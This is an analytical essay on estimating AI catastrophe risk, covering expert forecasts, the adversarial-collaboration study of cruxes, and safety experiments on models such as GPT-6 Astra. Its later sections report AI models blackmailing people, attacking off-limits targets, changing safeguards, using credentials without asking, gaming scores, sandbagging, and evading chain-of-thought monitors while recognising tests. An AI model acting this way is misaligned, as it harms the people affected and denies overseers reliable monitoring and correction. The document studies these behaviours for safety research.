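| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two experts could both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% in a survey for different reasons. One claims to know everything relevant, as if AI were a die with a known number of bad faces. The other has seen almost nothing and relies on a little evidence that points three to one against catastrophe.

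The two experts should react very differently to new evidence. Suppose research moves 0.1 of the second expert's ignorance into certainty that there will be no catastrophe. The three numbers become [0.001, 0.103, 0.896], and Lohn's formula gives a probability of catastrophe of about 1%. If the same amount moved into certainty of catastrophe, the formula would give 97%. The first expert has no ignorance to resolve. It is therefore hard to say what would lower someone's estimate of 25% without knowing how much evidence they think supports it.

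Lohn uses the same method to show that apparent opponents may partly agree. In the Institute's 2023 study, the worried group gave a 25% chance of catastrophe and the sceptics 0.1%. The worried group could have had [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] in mind and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked them for these numbers, so this is only a possibility. Judging by the groups' actual arguments, Lohn thinks they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

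The distinction also affects how to combine experts' views. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and they have independent evidence. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both have evidence for catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If the remainder represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard method, Dempster's rule, gives a combined Belief of 4.2%, because each expert also adds strong evidence against catastrophe. If they have only read the same papers, neither calculation applies, and something like an average is appropriate. Most AI researchers share much of their evidence, so a thousand of them agreeing on 10% should add much less confidence in that figure than a thousand independent estimates would.

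Lohn admits that different rules for combining experts' judgments can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts would still be guessing the method's three numbers. The formula for probability also leaves out ignorance. Splitting the second expert's ignorance equally between the two outcomes would raise the probability from 25% to about 50%. Almost any unstudied disaster also has a Plausibility close to one, so a high figure may reflect missing research more than danger. Lohn still recommends that officials ask for a probability, but he would also have them ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

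### Survey results that would justify a lower estimate

A better sample could lower the estimate of someone who relies on the researcher surveys. AI Impacts could pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and pay them enough that nearly all answered. If these researchers were far less worried than the people who originally replied, the average for the whole group would fall well below 18%. Someone whose estimate is based on arguments about how AI systems behave would have much less reason to change it.

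Evidence that more accurate forecasters give lower estimates would be more persuasive. The Institute could score its panel on questions closely related to the danger, such as how often AI systems evade their operators' controls, how much damage the systems do, and how quickly companies and governments respond. If the people who did best consistently gave lower estimates of existential risk than everyone else, their estimates would deserve extra weight. If that result were twice as likely when no catastrophe is coming as when one is, it would lower an estimate of 10% to about 5%. If the most accurate people gave higher estimates than everyone else, the estimate should rise.

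Experts' reasons would also help, as long as nobody counted a reason and the lower estimate based on it as separate evidence. If the researchers' median fell to 1% because a new method had made AI systems easier to control, the method would be the main evidence, and others could check it. A similar fall without any stated reason might only mean that the subject had become less fashionable. Lohn's two extra questions would help tell these cases apart, because an expert who had learned something reassuring should report stronger evidence against a catastrophe and less ignorance, as well as a lower probability.

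## Studies of what would change people's minds

A survey shows how high people think the risk is, but not what would change their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that argument alone had moved few people in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged for long enough, or that nobody had argued the case for worry well.

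The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) followed in the journal Risk Analysis.

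### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the results don't show how common either view is.

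The sceptics began by reading essays that set out the case for worry, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. Both sides debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

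Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but mostly not because of the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were reacting to the new attention from policymakers and the public to AI risk. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

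Misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement either. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The sceptics did omit one notable argument made by concerned participants, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. This is the reasoning behind the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues.

### What an answer is worth

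Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. All but one of these questions concerned events before or around 2030. For each event, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did.

Nobody asked them for the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The organisers worked that out from the other answers. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event, then

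P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

This is correct for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, but it means half of the results were calculated rather than stated by anyone. The organisers had to drop thirteen inconsistent answers, about 2% of the total.

They then ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far, on average, the answer to a question would move someone's estimate. For the concerned participant from the opening section, the estimate of 25% has a 20% chance of falling to 6.2% and an 80% chance of rising to 29.7%. Of 1,000 futures this person considers equally likely, 250 end in catastrophe, 200 include the reassuring answer, and about 12 do both (6.2% of 200). The reassuring answer therefore appears in 12 of the 250 catastrophic futures (5%) and 188 of the 750 others (25%), which gives a likelihood ratio of one fifth.

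The value of information combines the size of both moves with their probabilities:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is zero when the answer doesn't change the estimate, and it grows as the new estimate, q, moves away from the old one, p. With base-10 logarithms, the question in the example has a value of about 0.013. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.244 to the same person, so the question has about 5% of that value.

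That was typical of each person's best question, which had a median value of 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. But the best question differed between people in the same group, and no single question due by 2030 was worth more than 2.4% to the median concerned participant or 1.2% to the median sceptic.

### Results that would reassure the concerned group

A question can have a low value of information and still matter a great deal if the unlikely answer arrives. These are the events that would have lowered the concerned group's median most from its starting point of 25%:

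| Event by 2030 | Chance the group gave it | Estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to the alignment problem, in principle | 5% | 2% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% |
| A capable language model that never describes violence | 10% | 8% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% |
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% |

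Two of these tests depend on the judgement of people who are already worried. For the alignment question, a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether there was a theoretical solution that "most people who thought about this carefully agree should work". The other test is whether at least three of five named researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) will say they have halved their estimates.

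For the question about violence, developers would have to show, partly through "robust theoretical reasoning", that a model refused to describe violence whatever anyone typed, while it stayed good at other tasks. Several participants said that this would require a much deeper understanding of what goes on inside a language model. That understanding would have reassured them, rather than the refusals, which alone would not make a model much safer.

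A pause or a collapse in investment could only delay advanced AI. A delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 more than the chance that one ever happens.

Most participants also seem to have treated each event as a sign of what else had happened, so their answers do not measure how the event itself would change the risk. For example, a government might require safety tests because AI had already done something frightening, so someone could be more worried after hearing of the law and still think the law itself reduced the risk. The table therefore shows what would reassure people, but not which policies would make them safer.

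### Results that would alarm the sceptics

Theoretical progress hardly mattered to the sceptics. They also gave an alignment solution a 5% chance, but it would have left their median at 0.1%. What would have moved them was AI doing something dangerous, or people they trusted becoming worried:

| Event by 2030 | Chance the group gave it | Estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two disasters caused by AI, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% |
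| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% |
| AI swings a democratic election without instructions | 0.3% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction | 20% | 0.75% |

The evaluators in the second row are METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or any group with similar aims. By the end of 2030, they would have to conclude from tests in real-world or very similar conditions that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". This finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That multiplies the odds by about ten, so the median sceptic regarded it as strong evidence, but their estimate would still be far below the concerned group's.

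Sceptics could also become less worried, but their median estimate was already only 0.1%. A collapse in investment would halve it to 0.05%, and a six-month pause would lower it to 0.09%.

Among the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the one with the highest value of information for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed their peers would have good reasons for changing their minds, and were not planning simply to copy them. Participants did not extend this trust to the other side. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all if the alignment researchers became less worried, and one sceptic explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

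Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would have kept the same estimate whether or not the American economy grew by 4% a year, the government required AI testing, or AI became a partisan issue. Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of models pursuing the instrumental goals that Bostrom described would not have changed the estimate either. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce. To change these people's minds, a researcher would have to show the behaviour under conditions that are hard to arrange on purpose.

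### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

METR's question did more than any other to bring the two sides together. It was the most effective one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. Even so, it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. Two participants, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael, show why:

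| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael move in the same direction but end up further apart. They come closer only if METR does not find them, and only because Yael becomes less worried. Blake put the chance that METR would find them at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. At a compromise probability of about 22%, the expected gap between Blake and Yael is between 21 and 22 points.

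The narrowing depends on that compromise. If we use Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her possible moves cancel out and Blake barely moves. The two should therefore expect to converge only to the extent that Blake is right about what METR will find. All of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing, and the organisers calculated the figures for that case without asking anybody.

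A sceptic's low estimate also limits how far the answer to any question can be expected to move it. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will be 1% in 2030, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%. Sceptics consider most of the events that would sharply raise their estimates very unlikely.

The answers to some questions would be expected to widen disagreement. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, a concerned participant called Riley would lower their own from 30% to 15%, and otherwise would raise it to about 34%. A sceptic called Claire, who put the risk at one in a billion, would keep the same estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not become less worried, so by the study's measure, their disagreement would be expected to grow by about 10%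 once they learned the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer further explanations. Seven years of evidence may not be enough to settle a question about 2100, the participants may have missed better cruxes, and people may picture different things when they read the same question. For example, when asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that only technically meets the definition. If both saw the same event, they might react more similarly than their forecasts suggest.

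### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The new question covered extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group's median implied a 40% chance of at least one of these in the next thousand years, and the sceptics' a 30% chance. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

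| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The concerned group placed nearly all of the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the millennium. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

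The sceptics gave several reasons for this delay. A small share of important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might take much longer to develop than software. Societies might also not use powerful AI widely, either by choice or because they find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

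The two sides disagree about more than the date. The wider category includes outcomes that humanity could recover from, and the two sides remained far apart on the worst ones. Their median estimates were 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and 12% and 0.02% for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100.

Worried people and sceptics disagree enough about timing that evidence about it should change both groups' estimates. Proof that institutions take decades to give capable AI real authority would lower a worried person's estimate for this century. If companies and armies gave AI authority within a few years of being able to, a sceptic whose estimate is low because they expect slow adoption would have to raise it.

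### Do people know what would move them?

These results all depend on participants predicting their own reactions, and there are signs that they predicted badly. In the ten-minute exercise, the concerned group's median would have risen to 37% after two disasters caused by AI, the second much larger than the first. When the same people spent an hour on the question, the disasters would have lowered their median to 17%. Their answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Such disasters would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting before it was too late.

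Participants also said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates. If the United States had carried out at least four of twelve proposed AI policies, the concerned group's median would have fallen only to 20%. But during the same eight weeks, one member of that group lowered an estimate from 60% to 30% because political attention had increased.

People can disagree about whether the same event should make them more or less worried about AI. The organisers asked participants how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said they would become more worried, eight said less worried, and four said their level of worry would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful systems, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous ones were coming.

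Another gap is that nobody said what they would think if several events happened together. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of one fifth, would lower an estimate of 25% to about 1.3%. But an alignment solution would probably also persuade the alignment researchers, so applying the full update for each would count the same discovery twice. A separate project at the Institute addresses this with conditional trees. AI experts estimate the probability of one event, then the probability of a second event both if the first happens and if it doesn't, and so on along each branch. The second event then counts only for what it adds to the first.

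These weaknesses make the exact figures in the tables unreliable, especially since each group had only eleven people. The broad pattern is more believable because it fits the reasons people gave. The concerned group wanted evidence that somebody understood how to make AI safe, and the sceptics wanted evidence that AI was dangerous.

### Is the claim unfalsifiable?

Some critics argue that people worried about AI would not accept any evidence against their view. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize about the pair's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI trained by anything like today's methods will develop alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

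Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about models that already exist, not for an example of a murderous superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite several cases of bad behaviour, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and writing computer worms, and models choosing in a made-up scenario to kill someone to save themselves. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail and self-preservation are human failings, so these cases fit the idea that AI has human drives at least as well as the idea that it has alien ones.

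Yudkowsky and Soares also give little weight to friendly behaviour, because developers trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone.

They are right that a model's bad behaviour cannot count as evidence if its good behaviour never does, but the cookies are a poor comparison. People trust their colleagues' baking because they have long experience of colleagues, who almost never poison anyone. Nobody has experience of AI systems that could take over the world and chose not to. A commenter called S.K. makes the related point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that a system might not attempt a takeover unless it knew it could succeed. The lack of takeover plots among today's models is therefore only weak evidence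 about what more powerful ones would do.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that training an AI is more like bringing up a child than like evolution. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds very little of what a brain ends up knowing, whereas training adjusts every number in a model directly. A person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also reject the idea that developers will get only one chance to make a superintelligent system safe. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not conquer the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix mistakes. As evidence that people can already do this, they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which made models far more obedient.

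This argument gives someone who relied mainly on the comparison with evolution a reason to lower their estimate. If Barnett and colleagues are right, faults should show up while systems are still weak enough to correct, and the corrections should last as the systems improve. Evidence against their view would include a fault that a capable model hid from its developers, or a fix that worked on one model and failed on a stronger one. But nobody can test their claim that people will keep control, or the opposite claim, on a system capable of taking control until such a system exists.

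More confident forecasts are also more exposed to evidence. Suppose advanced AI arrives and people remain safely in control for the rest of the century. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would have given this outcome a 99% chance, and someone who had put it at 99% would have given it a 1% chance, so the evidence would favour the 1% forecast by 99 to 1. It would favour that forecast over one of 20% by only about 1.2 to 1. The confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis therefore makes it easier to refute than the moderate estimates, although the refutation would come late.

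The adversarial collaboration gives a more direct answer to the charge that worry about AI is unfalsifiable. Its concerned participants named in advance five results that would bring their median estimate to 10% or lower, so the worry is not unfalsifiable in general. A weaker version of the charge still has some merit, because the reassuring results that would lower the estimate most were unlikely, and the likelier ones would change it little. If METR finds none of the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned group's median falls only from 25% to about 23%. The sceptics are no easier to persuade, since nothing on the list of 37 questions would have raised their median above 1.3%.

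About half the time allowed for these tests has passed. As of October 2026, no enforced international agreement has halted AI development for six months, companies are investing far more in AI than they did in 2021, and no one has presented a solution to alignment that most specialists accept. These results should make little difference to the concerned group, which had not expected anything different.

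The alarming tests are harder to score. One is met if developers disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power without instructions, for example by hacking, manipulating people or trying to copy itself. The behaviour reported for Claude Opus 4 resembles some of these examples, but the developer must also disable or destroy the system, and it is unclear from the wording whether pausing or withholding a model would count. METR's question requires a formal conclusion about three abilities together, so a single escape from a test environment would not be enough. An AI proof of one of the Millennium Prize Problems would meet another condition, but participants expected it to barely change their estimates.

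A better test would concern something that both sides make predictions about and that researchers can check within a few years, such as whether training carries over to new situations. Researchers could train a model to avoid a certain kind of harm, leave some situations out of the training, and then put a more capable version into those situations when it could gain from doing the harm. Barnett and colleagues' comparison with upbringing predicts that the training will usually carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts that it often will not, at least when the model does not realise it is being tested. If both sides wrote down beforehand how often they expected the training to fail, the result would count against one of them.

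## Experiments on AI models

Some researchers already test whether training carries over to new situations, and others look for conditions in which AI models behave badly. Unlike forecasts about 2100, these experiments give results within days, and other people can repeat them.

A controlled experiment compares conditions that differ in one respect. It can show that a behaviour is possible, how often it occurs in the conditions tested, and whether a change in training or instructions makes it rarer. It can't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use or what a more capable model would do. One clear case refutes the claim that models never do something, but no number of experiments without such a case can prove the claim.

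### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues took language models that normally behaved well and trained them further on programming answers that contained security flaws. As expected, the models then wrote insecure code. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the study, describes how they also began to give toxic answers to general questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised in programming.

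Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. One possible explanation is that giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user fits a generally malicious character, and the training pushed the models towards that character.

Thorstad objected that the standard examples of goal misgeneralisation come from very simple systems. Emergent misalignment weakens his objection because it is a related failure in large language models, although toxic answers are very different from an attempt to take power. The study also supports the premise that developers can't reliably predict how a system will behave. It is weaker evidence that the unexpected behaviour will be bad, because good behaviour might also spread from narrow training.

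### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Anthropic went further and gave models an opportunity to do harm, letting them act with considerable freedom in fictional scenarios and putting obstacles in the way of their goals. Models from every major developer it tested were sometimes willing to do harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. At the time of its report, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of the report.

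Critics object that researchers write these scenarios to produce bad behaviour. A model may just be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next step. Anthropic described the models as choosing harm through "deliberate strategic reasoning", but its researchers saw only text that looked like reasoning, followed by a harmful act.

The critics are right that such tests can't show how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The usual reply is that widely used models will also encounter unusual situations, and that engineers test bridges under loads they hope will never occur. If a model with access to email did blackmail someone, the harm to the victim would also be much the same whether the model was scheming or playing a role.

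A better reply is to make the scenarios more realistic. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) based a test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

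The clearer instructions cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. This supports the critics because it shows how much the rate depends on details of the setup. But a busy operator could easily forget to mention the internet.

Astra often reasoned that the network might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was, the test would be much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in the real world. AISI was still investigating this possibility when OpenAI released the model. AISI also noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that attacks only when it believes a network is simulated could therefore still harm a real one by mistake.

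### Does better training carry over?

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran the last comparison in this table.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
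| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The test with the off-limits target comes closest to settling the argument between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training but had not built training exercises around this kind of target. The training still carried over to it, as we would expect if training an AI is like bringing up a child.

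AISI's exercises also combined a hard hacking problem with out-of-bounds targets, and Astra attacked those targets in 12% of runs. So the training carried over to one new situation but did not prevent similar attacks in another. OpenAI's system card gives no rate for Sol in AISI's test, so the result doesn't show whether Astra behaved better than Sol there.

A small test can easily miss a rare behaviour. Apollo ran its task 10,000 times with Astra and found 17 cases of falsified data. If it had run the task only 100 times, as it did with Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of finding none. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

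OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, with simulated tools in place of the real ones. An automated monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra used a password-like credential without asking, and in another it changed a safeguard to complete a task. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks a day would produce about 630 serious cases.

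OpenAI attributes most of this misbehaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a loose reading of instructions. The monitor found no case in which either model acted as part of a broader misaligned plan. This is mild evidence against the view that current models have hidden long-term aims, although a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could miss an aim the model never writes down.

Good results from a developer should also move an estimate less because the developer chooses which models to release. OpenAI delays models that do not meet its standards, so the models it releases will tend to have good test results whether or not the tests measure the right thing. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of a model the company held back. This shows that the tests can affect a company's decisions, and that one well-behaved model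 does not guarantee that the next will behave as well.

### Automated research on known failures

Developers may soon leave much of the work of fixing such faults to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this approach on ten kinds of failure, including deception, power-seeking and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it and received a score. The agents then read one another's results and tried again.

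For each safety test, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. This rewarded methods that improved results on every test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

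For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so a developer who wants to remove a failure needs several ways of measuring it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so developers could afford to have agents try far more ideas.

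Another experiment more closely resembles the problem of controlling future systems, because the model doing the research was weaker than the one it was improving. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in a simulated behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this audit score, the 65% may overstate how well the improvement would carry over outside the audit.

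The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance. No flagged method was among the final results. The monitor may have missed other attempts.

These results are encouraging for faults that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in work people can't easily check, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not safe. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between measurable faults and work that is hard to check. They did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

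The study is most relevant to Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than risky ones. If a reader considers these results 1.5 times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true, the premise's probability would fall from 40% to about 31%, and Carlsmith's original total from 5.1% to about 4%. A larger reduction would require similar results for faults that nobody had listed in advance.

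### Why a pass is weak evidence

The harder a safety test is for a misaligned model to pass, the more reassuring a pass is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 80% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.8, and lowers the chance of misalignment only from 20% to about 17%. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is about 0.05, and the chance falls to about 1.2%.

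Failing the easier test would be far more informative than passing it. A misaligned model fails it 20% of the time and an aligned one 1% of the time, so a failure raises the chance of misalignment from 20% to 83%, while a pass lowers it only to about 17%.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can turn a hard test into an easy one. Suppose a misaligned model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise passes 5% of the time:

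| Share of tests it recognises | Chance it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| 79% | 80% | 16.8% |

Repeating the test helps if the model recognises it on only some runs. A misaligned model with a 50% chance of recognising the test on each run would have about a 1 in 600 chance of passing ten in a row. But repetition doesn't help if something about the set-up always reveals that it is a test.

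Astra mentions the possibility of a test more often than earlier models did. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original runs by various models. In Apollo's tests, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. Because Astra showed evaluation awareness this often and Apollo had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

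OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain the improvement in the coding tasks by leaving out every case in which either model showed signs of it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra was behaving well only for the test, but the check can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

### When reasoning becomes harder to read

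The check relied on Astra's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. Developers use other models to search this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain evidence of misconduct. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed.

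These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. But Astra can do much more than earlier models could without writing anything down. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long.

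Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. The news site Forkast, which calls this an improvement, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this ability and Sol scored 16.1%. OpenAI considers the increase undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning text can also leave out what a monitor is looking for.

Nobody has established what caused the increase in control. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen without text. OpenAI is fairly sure that this design did not cause the increase, which happened during reinforcement learning. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,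 urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

Harder-to-read reasoning should somewhat raise the risk estimate of anyone who counted on oversight to prevent a catastrophe. It also makes future favourable results less informative. If the next model mentions tests less often, researchers will need to find out whether it has stopped noticing them or just stopped writing about them. If reasoning keeps getting harder to read in future models, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

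### Planted faults and predictions made in advance

To test how reliable audits are, one team could train some models to pursue a hidden aim and leave others unaltered, and a team of auditors could try to tell them apart. If the auditors caught 59 out of 59 misaligned models, they could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in twenty of that kind. That would justify the worked example's 5% pass rate for misaligned models, provided the auditors did not also flag many of the unaltered models.

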